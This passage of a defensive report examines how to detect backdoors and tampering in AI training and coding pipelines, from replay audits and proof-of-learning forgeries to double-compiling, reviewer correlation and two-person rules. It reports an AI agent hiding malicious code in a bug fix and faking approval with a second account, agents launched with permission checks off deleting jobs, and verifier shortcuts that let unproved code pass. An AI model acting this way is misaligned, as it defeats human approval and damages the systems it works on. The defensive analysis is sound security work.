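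Auditing the whole run also takes a lot of computation. At the speed Gensyn reached per GPU, one H100 would need about 15 minutes to repeat a typical step and 2.4 years to repeat them all. Donaghy and colleagues want many independent volunteers to check individual steps until together they have covered the whole run. Until then, an altered step could be among those nobody has checked.

Badash and colleagues do not change the trainer's software. They fed chosen numbers to Nvidia's GPUs to work out how the chips add and round, and wrote a program that imitates this on an ordinary processor. It reproduced every result in multiplications of 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, for three generations of GPU and several number formats. The auditor needs to know only which GPU did the original work. But the method covers only matrix multiplication, the largest part of the computation, so the other operations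 and the order in which the software runs them must also match.

Exact reproduction would also help to check whether a provider is serving the approved model. Other tests for a substituted model, such as comparing patterns in its activations, need less computation, but Xia and colleagues note that they offer only statistical guarantees. They suit cases where a provider is suspected of saving money by serving a smaller model. A backdoored copy of the approved model might be too similar for them to detect.

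However, fine-tuning a backdoor into a model usually changes many weights slightly, which changes the final digits of the model's calculations for almost any request. An auditor with the approved weights could therefore detect the swap with an ordinary request, without knowing the trigger. She would need the probabilities the server calculated for each possible next token, because both models would often choose the same words. A heuristic that ignores small numerical differences would lose this advantage, and Badash and colleagues warn that a malicious provider might deliberately keep its changes within the tolerance.

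### How much does a trainer have to store?

An auditor can start a rerun only from a state that the trainer has kept. Take a model with one trillion parameters. A common arrangement uses about 14 bytes for each: 2 for the weight, 4 for a more precise copy of it, and 4 for each of the optimiser's two running averages. If training takes 100,000 steps and the trainer keeps everything, the totals are

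one state: 10¹² parameters × 14 bytes = 14 TB

all states: 14 TB × 100,000 = 1.4 million TB

all hashes: 32 bytes × 100,000 = 3.2 MB

The hashes would fit in an email, while the states would fill tens of thousands of large hard drives. Saving fewer states reduces the storage needed but makes the reruns longer.

| The trainer saves a state every | Storage | Most steps an auditor must rerun to check one |
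|---|---|---|
| step | 1,400,000 TB | 1 |
| 100 steps | 14,000 TB | 100 |
| 1,000 steps | 1,400 TB | 1,000 |

OPEN-1B's training run didn't keep the more precise copy of the weights, so each training state takes about 10 bytes per parameter, or 16 GB. Its checkpoints, saved every 100 steps, take roughly 13 TB, compared with 1,300 TB for all 80,957 steps.

The 3.2 MB of hashes can't replace the checkpoints, because a hash can only confirm a state that somebody already has. An auditor who wants to check step 50,000 can't recover the weights from their hash, so she would have to train the model from the beginning to get there. A list of hashes also doesn't show that any training took place, since a dishonest trainer could have hashed random numbers. And if the auditor's rerun gives a different hash at step 50,000, she can't tell whether the cause was a rounding error or a poisoned batch. An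 insider who wanted to hide tampering would therefore have good reason to delete old checkpoints and claim it was to save space.

### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

The first well-known scheme based on replay, *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), was meant to settle disputes over who owned a model. The trainer keeps a record of the data, the settings and a series of checkpoints, which somebody who stole only the finished model wouldn't have. A verifier reruns the training between some of the checkpoints and accepts the record if the results are close enough. The scheme is secure only if forging a record takes at least as much computation as training the model honestly.

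A few months later, *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2021) reported forgeries that took significantly less computation than real training. An adversarial example is an input with small changes chosen to produce a particular result. The forger starts from the finished model, invents a series of checkpoints leading up to it, and looks for small changes to the training data that make a rerun from one invented checkpoint end near the next. The rerun doesn't have to match the next checkpoint exactly, because the verifier allows for rounding errors.

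In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including most of the scheme's original authors, examined the assumptions that a secure version of proof-of-learning would need. They found that proving these assumptions would require solving open problems in learning theory, and concluded that nobody could develop a provably robust version without better understanding how deep learning finds its solutions.

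A forged training history could help someone hide a backdoor as well as a theft. An attacker could train a backdoored model and then invent a record in which the same weights came from harmless data. Requiring every bit to match would make this far harder, because the forger would have to reproduce each checkpoint exactly. *SciCheck* allows differences within a tolerance, which the auditor calibrates on training she has done herself, but a forger might still be able to fit a false record within it.

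### Proofs of training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) shifts the focus from who trained the model to which data the trainer used. It defines a proof of training data as any protocol that lets a trainer convince a verifier which data produced a set of weights.

Their protocol requires the trainer to commit to the random seed in a way the verifier can check. Training software uses random numbers to set the initial weights and shuffle the data, so a dishonest trainer could otherwise try many seeds until one gave a convenient result.

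Another method relies on models' tendency to overfit temporarily, predicting an example unusually well just after training on it. The verifier can test a checkpoint on the examples that, according to the record, the model had just seen. If the trainer never used those examples, the model should do no better on them than on similar text from elsewhere. Choi and colleagues reported that their procedures caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time.

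Srivastava and colleagues object that the method works only for supervised learning, where the training data includes the right answers, and that models may not always overfit in this way. Donaghy and colleagues add that a probabilistic check could miss a backdoor because an attacker needs so few examples. The test for overfitting is better at confirming that the trainer used the examples on her list than at showing she used nothing else. To test for 250 extra documents, the verifier would need to know their contents.

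### Letting a referee settle disputes

Someone else can also repeat the entire run, with a referee called in only if the results differ. Srivastava and colleagues describe how this would work for a customer who pays a company to train a model. An auditor retrains the model from the same data and settings, then the company and the auditor each build a Merkle tree of their checkpoints, and the two roots match only if every checkpoint does.

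If the root hashes don't match, the two sides compare hashes further down the tree, halving the range each time, until they find the last checkpoint on which they agree and the first on which they differ. With 100,000 checkpoints, this takes about 17 comparisons. A judge then reruns only the training between those two checkpoints to see who is right. This also protects an honest trainer from a false accusation. A trainer who refuses to reveal part of her tree fails the audit.

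*Verde* (2025) applies the same principle with RepOps, the software later used for OPEN-1B, so that honest parties on different hardware get identical results. The customer doesn't have to know which party is honest, as long as one of them is. *Verde* acknowledges that this requires a supply of trainers who are unlikely to collude or to share a fault, as they might if they all rented machines in the same data centre. Somebody also has to pay them for the training and for their part in any dispute.

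Verifying a leading model this way would cost at least as much as a second training run. The company would also have to show its weights and data to an outsider who could afford such a run, probably a competitor or a government. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), which discusses how governments could verify compliance with rules on large training runs, predicts that trainers would refuse to hand over their weights and data, so verifiers would have to work without direct access to them.

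### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a trainer show that a computation was correct without revealing the weights or data. The trainer makes a cryptographic commitment to the weights and data, runs the computation, and produces a proof that anyone can check without repeating the work or trusting a chip maker.

Much of the method rests on a procedure called sumcheck, since a neural network's work consists largely of long sums. Suppose the trainer claims that a function f, with two inputs that can each be 0 or 1, has the total

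f(0,0) + f(0,1) + f(1,0) + f(1,1) = v

So that the verifier doesn't have to add up all the terms, the trainer sends her a formula, g(x), which is supposed to equal f(x,0) + f(x,1). The verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) = v. She then picks a random number r from a very large range and asks the trainer to show that f(r,0) + f(r,1) = g(r), a sum half as long as the original. If the trainer lied about v, any formula that passed the first check must be wrong, and a wrong formula almost never agrees with the right one at a random point. Each further round halves the sum again, so a million terms take 20 rounds. At the end, the verifier checks a single value of f against the trainer's commitment.

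Producing the proof takes far more work than checking it. The trainer has to redo the calculation in a special kind of whole-number arithmetic that AI chips aren't built for, and account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving a single step of LoRA fine-tuning on a model with 7 billion parameters uses about 2.9 TB of GPU memory in total. The job fits on an 80 GB GPU only because the software handles one layer at a time.

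In 2024, the state of the art for proving a full training step was Kaizen, which was tested on a small image model. It took about 15 minutes per step, according to Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) in *zkLLMPoT*. Later systems handle much larger models but prove less. *zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) and *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) cover only LoRA fine-tuning.

| Source | What the proof shows | Largest model | Time to produce it |
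|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | One LoRA step followed the declared procedure | 13 billion parameters | 122–249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion |
| *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* | The same | Xia and colleagues list no size | 17–31 seconds |
| Liang and colleagues | A finished model gets a certain score on an auditor's text | 13 billion parameters | 131 seconds for the operations covered |

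Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step with Liao's system takes about a thousand times as long as running the step. When they ran the system on a 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens of input, it took 327 seconds and needed more memory than a 40 GB GPU has. At 249 seconds per step, a fine-tuning job of 10,000 steps would take almost 29 days to prove. At the faster rate in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, proving the same number of steps would take about two days, and a laptop could check the combined proof in 132 milliseconds.

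None of this is close to covering the full training of a leading model. If the thousandfold overhead applied there, proving a 90-day run on the same hardware would take almost 250 years. Proofs for fine-tuning may be useful sooner, for instance when a bank pays an outside company to adapt a coding model to the bank's software and wants to be sure the company used only the agreed examples.

Liang and colleagues avoid the work of proving each training step by verifying only the finished model's performance. The trainer commits to the final weights, the auditor then chooses test text, and the trainer proves how well those weights perform on it. The trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test or swap in a better one, and the computation required doesn't depend on how long training took. But a backdoored model could also score well, and the proof of its score would be valid.

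Zero-knowledge proofs can also show which model produced an answer. According to Xia and colleagues, one system took 803 seconds to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model had processed 2,048 tokens correctly. Few developers would wait 13 minutes for each reply, so a provider might prove only a random sample of replies. Xia and colleagues also list a much faster result from the vendor Attestable, which reported 53 tokens per second with Google's 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4 on one GPU. That would be fast enough for some real uses, but the figure comes from the vendor's blog post and has not been peer reviewed.

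The proofs generally cover a version of the model whose weights have been rounded to simplify the arithmetic. They don't apply if the company serves a different version.

### When the poison is in the declared data

Attestation, replay and zero-knowledge proofs all test whether a computation followed its description. If the description includes poisoned data or malicious code, a run that follows it will still pass.

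This could happen even with a model as unusually open as OPEN-1B. Its training data contains about 332 million documents from four public collections, roughly 80% of it from the web. Gensyn relied mostly on the filtering that the collections' publishers had already done. Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training data was enough to make models of similar size produce gibberish. If somebody had planted that many in one of the four collections, every step of OPEN-1B's training would still replay perfectly. Donaghy and colleagues say that an audit doesn't remove a model's biases. An audit does rule out undisclosed data in the steps that people have checked, and because the data is public, investigators who became suspicious could search it.

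A zero-knowledge proof can guarantee that the trainer used a certain dataset while keeping its contents secret, so outsiders can't check it for poisoned data.

Malicious training code, such as a hidden change to the loss calculation, passes in the same way, because an auditor who reruns it will reproduce the backdoor exactly. Even reading the code may not reveal a problem in the underlying tools. Gensyn used RepOps, a library it describes as proprietary, both to train OPEN-1B and to let others audit it. Nothing suggests that anyone has tampered with RepOps, but if someone had altered it before training began, the audit would reproduce the effects of the alteration and all the hashes would match.

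## Can an independently built second system expose a compromised one?

One way to expose tampering in RepOps would be to replay OPEN-1B's training with a second library, written by other people to do the same arithmetic in the same order. If someone had altered RepOps, the hashes would differ. David A. Wheeler used the same idea against Thompson's self-copying compiler attack. This approach works well for ordinary software but is much harder to apply to AI models because two uncompromised models rarely give identical answers.

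### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler calls his method diverse double-compiling. He described it in a 2005 paper, *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, and proved that it works, under stated assumptions, in his 2009 dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*. Henry Spencer had posted the basic idea online in 1998.

Suppose a programmer has a suspect compiler binary, A, and the source code, s, from which it was supposedly compiled. She also has a second compiler, T, from a different origin.

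1. She compiles s with A and checks that the result is identical to A. If it isn't, something she doesn't control, such as a timestamp, is affecting the output, and she has to fix that first.
2. She compiles s with T. The resulting compiler consists of different machine code from A, because T translates source code in its own way, but it should behave exactly as A is supposed to.
3. She uses this new compiler to compile s again.
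4. She compares the final result with A, bit for bit.

If c(s, X) means the result of compiling s with compiler X, the test is whether

c(s, c(s, T)) = A

The second compilation makes an exact comparison possible. Wheeler's example is a short program that prints the value of 2 + 2. Two compilers will turn it into different binaries, but both binaries will print 4. In the same way, two differently built copies of one compiler should produce the same output when they compile the same source. The suspect binary never runs in steps 2 and 3, so it cannot insert anything.

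Thompson's compiler would have passed the first step, because the infected binary rebuilds itself. But with a clean second compiler, the third step should have produced the smaller, clean version, which would not have matched the infected binary.

Wheeler demonstrated the method on the Tiny C Compiler, the much larger GCC, and two small Lisp compilers, one of which contained a deliberate attack.

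### What the method assumes

The most important assumption is that T doesn't contain the same attack. T could still have a backdoor aimed at some other program, as long as nothing in it interferes with compiling s. It can also be slow and lack most of the features programmers want, because it only has to compile one program.

Wheeler suggests several ways to make a shared attack less likely. T should come from a different team and ideally should never have been compiled with A, because A could have planted something in it. A compiler from long before A existed is a good choice, if the programmer can get it from the original disks. She can also use different hardware and a different operating system, or rename variables in s so that a hidden trigger may not match it. If she repeats the test with several different compilers as T, the attacker must have corrupted all of them to avoid detection.

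The method also requires that T support any unusual language features in s, and that the compiler that s describes always give the same output for the same input. A mismatch may come from an unmet requirement or an ordinary compiler bug rather than tampering. Wheeler ran into such a bug in his test of the Tiny C Compiler.

A match shows that the binary corresponds to the source, but the source may still contain a backdoor, so somebody has to read it. Reading only the latest version isn't enough. Wheeler describes a "pop-up" attack, in which the attacker adds self-copying code to the source of one release and removes it from the next. The code survives in the binaries even though the current source looks clean. He therefore recommends repeating the test for every release, or at least regularly.

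### Reproducible and bootstrappable builds

A reproducible build gives bit-for-bit the same output from the same inputs, so several organisations can build a program on separate machines and compare hashes. If an attacker who controls one of the machines alters its output, that machine's hash will differ from the others.

An independent rebuild could have exposed the malicious TanStack packages if TanStack's builds were reproducible. Rebuilding them from the source code named in their provenance records, without the poisoned cache, would have produced clean packages. A registry that waited for a matching rebuild before offering a package could have blocked the attack.

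Reproducible builds don't stop Thompson's attack on their own, because everyone who uses the same infected compiler will get the same infected program. Double-compiling deals with that problem, but the programmer still has to find a second compiler she can trust.

Bootstrappable builds offer a way to make an independent second compiler. Developers start with a binary small enough for a person to check completely and use it to build a very simple tool from source. They use that tool to build a more capable one, and repeat the process until they reach a modern compiler. In 2022, it became possible to build the operating system Guix from a 357-byte binary. Near the end of such a chain, the Tiny C Compiler can build GCC 4.7, which can build newer versions of GCC.

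Working out which old version can build which newer one can take a lot of work. Some tools also depend on each other. For example, the build tool Gradle needs the Kotlin language, which needs both Gradle and an earlier copy of itself. Even a complete chain doesn't rule out tampered hardware or malicious source code at one of the stages.

Much of an AI coding system is ordinary software, including the client, the scaffold, the training libraries and the machine-learning compiler, and a company could apply these methods to it. The company wouldn't have to publish its code. Wheeler suggests that a widely trusted organisation could run the check on proprietary software and publish only the hash of the approved binary.

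### Why a mismatch between models proves nothing

Double-compiling works because a compiler's source code determines how the compiler should behave, and a model has nothing equivalent. Two untampered training runs on the same data rarely produce identical weights, so a second company that retrained a suspect model would almost certainly get a mismatch. Gensyn's fixed arithmetic makes repeated runs produce the same weights, but the second run would then reproduce any backdoor too.

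Comparing the code that two models write doesn't help much either. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 models solve 224 programming problems and scored how similar the solutions were in wording, structure and data flow, where 1 means identical. In C++, solutions from different models averaged 0.55, and even repeated solutions from the same model scored only 0.76.

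A defender could run the two programs and compare what they do. But a difference might be an accidental bug, and agreement would cover only the inputs the defender tried. Wheeler's test needs just one input, the compiler's own source, whereas a coding model receives a wide variety of requests, and a backdoor may affect very few of them.

### Having models rank one another's code

McDanel proposed a statistical comparison that doesn't require identical programs. Several models each write a solution to the same request. Every other model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of that solution. For a solution with *n* tokens, the score from one of these models is

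L = (log P₁ + log P₂ + … + log Pₙ) / *n*

where P₁ is the probability the model gives to the first token, P₂ the probability it gives to the second after seeing the first, and so on. The system averages the scores from all the other models and picks the solution they find most natural. If one compromised model inserts something strange, the others should give it a low probability, and its solution should lose.

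McDanel reported no experiment, so his work doesn't show how often the method would catch planted code. He stated two assumptions, that the models don't share the same hidden weakness and that the malicious part makes up a fairly large share of the solution.

The second assumption is a serious limitation because an attacker could hide a small flaw in a long file. Suppose that ordinary tokens have an average log probability of −0.5, and that five malicious tokens have −10 each. In a 50-token function, they lower the average from −0.5 to −1.45, which is easy to see. In a 1,000-token file, they lower it only to about −0.55, which could be lost among normal differences in style.

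The flaw may not look unusual. Other models might rate a line that turns off certificate checking, like the one in Roesner and Kohno's experiments, as quite natural. This kind of ranking seems better at spotting strange code than insecure code.

### What a second reviewer adds

A more direct approach is to ask a second model to look for flaws in the first model's code. Its value depends on whether it notices what the first reviewer missed. For reviewers A and B,

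P(both miss) = P(A misses) × P(B misses, given that A missed)

Suppose reviewers A and B each miss 10% of flaws. If their misses are independent, B also misses 10% of the flaws that got past A, so only 1% of all flaws get past both. If they miss exactly the same flaws, 10% still get past both.

| Share of A's misses that B also misses | Share of all flaws that both miss | Flaws left from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
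| 10% (independent) | 1% | 10 |
| 50% | 5% | 50 |
| 100% | 10% | 100 |

A 10% miss rate is optimistic. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 on real vulnerabilities from Airbnb, where both authors work. The highest detection rate was 57% on 40 code changes that had introduced a vulnerability, and 69% in searches of 49 versions of the codebase that already contained one. If two reviewers each missed 43% of vulnerabilities, about 18% would get past both even if their misses were independent.

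*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) measured the benefit of using a different model as reviewer, using 150 errors planted in AI-written code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two separate reviews by the model that had written the material found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%.

This result is weaker evidence for variety than it looks, because the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, GPT-5.4. The improvement may therefore have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A smaller outside model scored no higher than the original model reviewing its own work. The study also covered only 30 items, and Song could not fully verify the records of the same-model reviews. Nobody had designed the errors to escape a reviewer, as an attacker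 would.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

The broadest evidence comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. On another set, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

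Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models tended to agree more in their errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Better models may therefore be less independent as reviewers. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time when both were wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. The fact that two models come from different companies is therefore weak evidence that they have different origins.

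Later work on other subjects found similar patterns. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

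A vote can therefore discard the one correct answer. In security review, it would make more sense to let any reviewer's objection hold up a change until someone investigates. This would cause more false alarms. If each of two reviewers wrongly objects to 5% of sound changes, together they could hold up nearly 10%.

### Evidence from code

AI-written programs also tend to fail together, even though a program can be wrong in many more ways than a multiple-choice answer. Nogueira and colleagues found that about 66% of pairs of solutions failed the same ordinary tests significantly more often than chance would predict. The figure rose to 72% on unusual inputs, such as the largest permitted value, where security flaws often go unnoticed.

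A simulated vote among five programs raised the share of cases in which the program passed every test from 88% to 91%, which was only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed. When all five programs came from the same model, the vote achieved 24% of the possible improvement. Changing the instructions given to the models made almost no difference.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people independently write the same missile-launch program. In the new experiment, coding agents from several companies wrote the program, and 48 of their versions passed an initial test. Each of the 48 then processed the same million random inputs. On 429 of those inputs, at least two versions failed, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent.

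Many of the failures had the same cause. The specification required a check of whether three points fit inside a circle of a certain size. Agents from different companies calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but for a long, thin triangle a smaller circle can contain them.

Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program accounted for more than half of the single-program failures. Without it, the single-program average would have been about 173, so much of the gain came from outvoting that program. Outvoting one bad program could still be useful against an attack. If a compromised model wrote one of three versions of a small, critical component, the other two could outvote it whenever the backdoor changed the output.

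Different models also write code with some of the same security flaws. In *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code* (2026), three models wrote the same kinds of automation scripts, and only three of the vulnerabilities were unique to one model. For example, every script that watched folders for changes had a flaw that could give access to files outside the intended folder.

### Shared training data and deliberate attacks

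Models from competing companies make similar mistakes, and *The Oracle's Fingerprint* suggests this is because they have overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning on human feedback and similar designs. The paper didn't test these explanations separately, so shared data is a plausible cause but not an established one.

Wheeler considered a similar objection to his own method, double-compiling, because Knight and Leveson had shown that independent programmers make the same mistakes. He replied that the method is meant to detect a deliberate, self-copying attack, which two teams would be very unlikely to write by accident. The same argument gives some reassurance about models, since two models may both omit an input check without both having a backdoor for the same company's code.

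But an independently built second model protects a defender less here, for two reasons. First, a planted flaw can imitate an ordinary mistake, so the second model may overlook it even if that model isn't compromised. An attacker could even test many flaws on publicly available reviewers and use one that they all miss. Second, several companies' models could have the same backdoor if the companies all collected the same poisoned training documents from the web.

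Wheeler's advice about choosing a second compiler suggests that a second model should come from a different company and a different base model, and should not have been trained on the suspect model's output. A model that predates the suspected attack would be safer in this last respect but probably a worse reviewer. A defender often can't check these conditions without a full bill of materials for each model.

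*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can replace human reviewers and recommends that several different agents agree on a change before it goes through. It concedes that a model may miss the kinds of flaw it tends to write itself. Something similar happened in Roesner and Kohno's experiments, where three copies of one model all approved turning off certificate checks. The paper also warns that an attacker can put instructions to the reviewing agent in the code. The same instructions might fool several reviewers at once.

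### Machine-checked proofs

A mathematical proof can reduce the need for a second system. *AlgoVeri* (2026), a benchmark for writing programs with such proofs, divides a verified program into three parts: a specification of what the program must do, the code, and a proof that the code meets the specification. Finding a proof can be very hard, but a separate program can check it mechanically. In a system such as Lean, a small core program does the final check. A wrong proof fails the check whether an honest engineer or a compromised model wrote the code and the proof.

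An attacker could still exploit a weak specification. Suppose the rule for a login program is "If the password is correct, let the user in." Thompson's altered login satisfies this rule because it accepts the correct password, even though it also accepts his own. The rule has to be "Let the user in if, and only if, the password is correct." A model that wrote the specification, the code and the proof could use the weaker rule and supply a valid proof that the code satisfies it.

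A person therefore has to read or write the specification. This is often much less work than reading the code, and the result doesn't depend on another model's judgement. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues for specifications as an outside check because AI reviewers can share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code. But whoever reads or writes the specification has to think of everything that matters. A program proven to give the right answers can still leak a password if the specification doesn't cover leaks.

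She also needs to check for shortcuts. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has settings that make it accept a statement without proof or skip part of a program. These settings have legitimate uses, but a model could use them to make unproved code pass verification. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026), which examines how verified code written by AI can fail, refers to these settings. An automatic search can find them, so a company could reject any change that adds one without approval.

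AI has made large proofs more practical. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that coding agents working in parallel ported CompCert, a verified C compiler, to Lean in six weeks. CompCert comes with a proof that the programs it produces behave as their source code says. Translating an existing compiler and its proofs is easier than creating them, so six weeks isn't a good estimate for a new project of this size. Still, the port is far larger than the short exercises researchers usually use to test AI-written proofs.

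A verified compiler could also serve as the second compiler in Wheeler's test. Wheeler suggested proving a simple compiler correct for this purpose, but added that there must be evidence that the running program is the one that was proved correct. *CompCert4Lean* and the program that checks its proofs are both source code, which another compiler has to turn into binaries. A defender worried about tampering at that level could check the same proofs with a second checker, written by different people and built with different tools.

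## How can developers and governments limit who can alter the pipeline?

A specification, a second compiler or a signed list of approved weights protects a company only if attackers can't change it too. Developers therefore need rules about who can change what, and governments can test or require those rules.

### Approval by two people

Under a two-person rule, one person proposes a sensitive change and another must approve it before the system carries it out. Anthropic compares this to a vault that opens only when two people use their keys. The rule protects against an insider acting alone and against an outsider who has stolen one employee's login.

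Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for editing training data, updating data filters and deploying a new model. For a new model, someone should also check independently that the deployed copy matches an approved checkpoint. The company would record who approved the model, which tests it went through and how it was supposed to behave. Investigators would need that description to recognise unauthorised behaviour.

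The two-person approval rule assumes that two accounts belong to two people. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested AI agents with their usual safeguards removed and deliberately gave them internet access. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), one agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project by hiding it in a genuine bug fix, then used a second account it controlled to fake an approval. A company can make this harder by giving each employee a hardware security key, but a public project usually can't.

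The rule also slows work down, because the second person has to be available and know enough to judge the change. Companies usually keep an override for urgent repairs, and a senior insider could use it to avoid the rule. Each use of the override should therefore alert people who don't report to the person who used it.

### Limiting what an agent can do

A coding agent with narrow credentials can reach only what its current task requires. If a stranger tricks the agent through a bug report, or the model is compromised, the credentials limit the damage.

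ai.rud.is describes an incident at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused the agent to start other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes it meant to delete only its own jobs. A credential that covered only those jobs would have prevented the damage whatever the agent intended. Anthropic now has controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

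Suppliers' credentials need limits too. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models. For about two weeks they had access to Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. They did not take any model weights, and Anthropic cut off their access within 90 minutes of learning about it.

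Credentials should also expire quickly. Thoughtworks cites Wiz's research on a criminal group that attacked several development tools and used the stolen credentials within hours. A credential that lasts only a few minutes may expire before such a group can use it. But a short lifetime doesn't help if malware uses the credential immediately, as happened at TanStack.

These limits are inconvenient to maintain. Somebody has to work out which permissions each task requires, and an agent with too few will fail partway through. Engineers who are tired of fixing these failures may give every agent broad access.

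Even a well-restricted agent shouldn't release its own work. It can write a change in an isolated environment and submit it for approval. A separate system then builds and releases the approved version, using a publishing credential the agent can't access. An agent that has been tricked can still propose a bad change, but can't send it to customers itself.

This separation has to cover everything the release system reads. In the reported attack on Cline, the agent that sorted bug reports could plant files that the release job later used, even though it didn't publish anything itself. An agent that can edit the release system's instructions has the same kind of indirect control.

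### Logs that nobody can rewrite

An attacker who alters a dataset will want to remove the evidence. Write-once storage accepts new records but doesn't let anyone, even an administrator, change or delete old ones. Banerjee and Aarne recommend it for training data, along with regular rehashing and copies stored elsewhere. They also recommend logging every filter and transformation developers apply to the data, so that investigators can find the step where the poisoning happened.

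Write-once storage doesn't stop a bad change, correct a false entry, or preserve an event that nobody recorded. Anthropic couldn't confirm why the agent deleted those jobs, because its logs and automatic monitoring covered neither the employee's AI use nor the agents.

Switching off a control can also switch off its log. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its contractors' conversations without the filters that block dangerous biological requests. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the log of what they would have flagged, so Anthropic didn't notice the gap for eleven months. An attacker could exploit the same design, although this failure didn't involve tampering. A control's log should keep running when someone switches the control off, and should record the change.

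Complete logs are expensive to store and, like Cursor's old session records, can become a target themselves.

### Testing data filters with known-bad samples

An insider may find it easier to weaken the filter than to write poisoned data that gets past it. She could replace the filter with a less accurate version, or poison the examples that developers use to train it. Banerjee and Aarne suggest canary testing, in which the company plants samples that the filter should catch and investigates if they get through.

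Suppose a filter normally catches 99% of one type of poison. If the company plants 200 samples of it, the filter should miss about two. A filter that someone has weakened to catch only 90% should miss about 20, which is unlikely to happen by chance with a working filter. A test with ten samples would be much less useful, because the weakened filter would still catch all ten about a third of the time.

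The test measures only whether the filter catches the kinds of poison in the canaries. An attacker could add one exemption to the filter, such as for files containing a particular phrase, and it would still catch every canary without that phrase. An insider who knew the canaries could also write a filter that caught those and little else, so different people should choose the canaries and maintain the filter. The company also has to keep a list of the canaries so that, before training starts, it can remove any that get through.

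Keeping the filters secret makes them harder to evade. Banerjee and Aarne suggest dividing the work among teams so that few people understand the whole system, but acknowledge that this could reduce productivity and produce worse filters. It would also give more power to the few people who understand the whole system.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) shows why it helps to test a check as well as run it. Anthropic reviewed a sample of its post-training data and rewards for conflicts with the published principles it wants Claude to follow. The review found nothing that existing processes weren't already catching, so Anthropic stopped running it routinely, and a recent rerun flagged nothing. The data may well have been fine, but a check that can't recognise a problem would also flag nothing. Planting samples with known conflicts would help to distinguish these two possibilities.

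### Delaying updates to developer tools

Many attacks on developer tools last less than a day. A company that waited 24 hours before installing new versions would probably have avoided both the altered Claude Code extension and the malicious version of Cline, though it would have had to wait longer to avoid the Amazon Q extension.

Thoughtworks recommends installing proven versions, introducing updates in stages or allowing a short review period. Delaying an update helps only if somebody examines it in the meantime. If every customer waited and no researcher looked, customers would install the same malicious version later. An attacker could also write code that does nothing until the usual waiting period is over.

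A delay also leaves known security holes open for longer, so Thoughtworks suggests a faster route for urgent, verified patches. Attackers would want to use that route too, so a company shouldn't let a release through just because its notes call it a security fix. It could check the signature and confirm the release with the maker through another channel.

### How much can people still review?

With a 45-fold increase in their code, Anthropic's engineers can read about 2% of it if they spend as much time on review as in 2024 and read at the same speed. If two people must read each approved line, that falls to about 1%. Sakib, Banik and Jadliwala (2026), in *Trust but Verify?*, warn that the security risks coding agents introduce in high-impact files can outpace human review.

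A company that requires human approval for every change may get many approvals from people who haven't read the code. This could be worse than openly reviewing only some of the code, because anyone checking the records would think all of it had been reviewed.

The 2% would be better used on the files where a small change can do the most damage, such as the loss calculation, the data filters, the release workflow and the code that checks passwords. Attackers can respond by hiding flaws in other files, so those still need automatic checks. Anthropic lists AI-assisted review of code changes among its blocking measures, but an AI reviewer may miss the same kinds of flaws as the model that wrote the code.

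Human approval still makes sense for rare decisions with serious consequences. A company releases a new model far less often than it merges code, so two people can take their time over each release. They can also check specific facts, such as whether the hash matches and whether the tests ran on this copy, instead of judging thousands of lines of unfamiliar code.

### What Anthropic says it does

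Anthropic's published policies cover many of these controls, but much of its security work is meant to stop people from stealing weights. The measures it introduced under its ASL-3 standard, which applies to its more dangerous models, include limits on outgoing data, change management and two-party authorisation. Limiting outgoing data makes it harder to copy a huge file of weights out of the company, but it doesn't stop an insider from altering the weights where they are stored.

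| Measure | Theft or tampering | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on outgoing data | Theft | In place |
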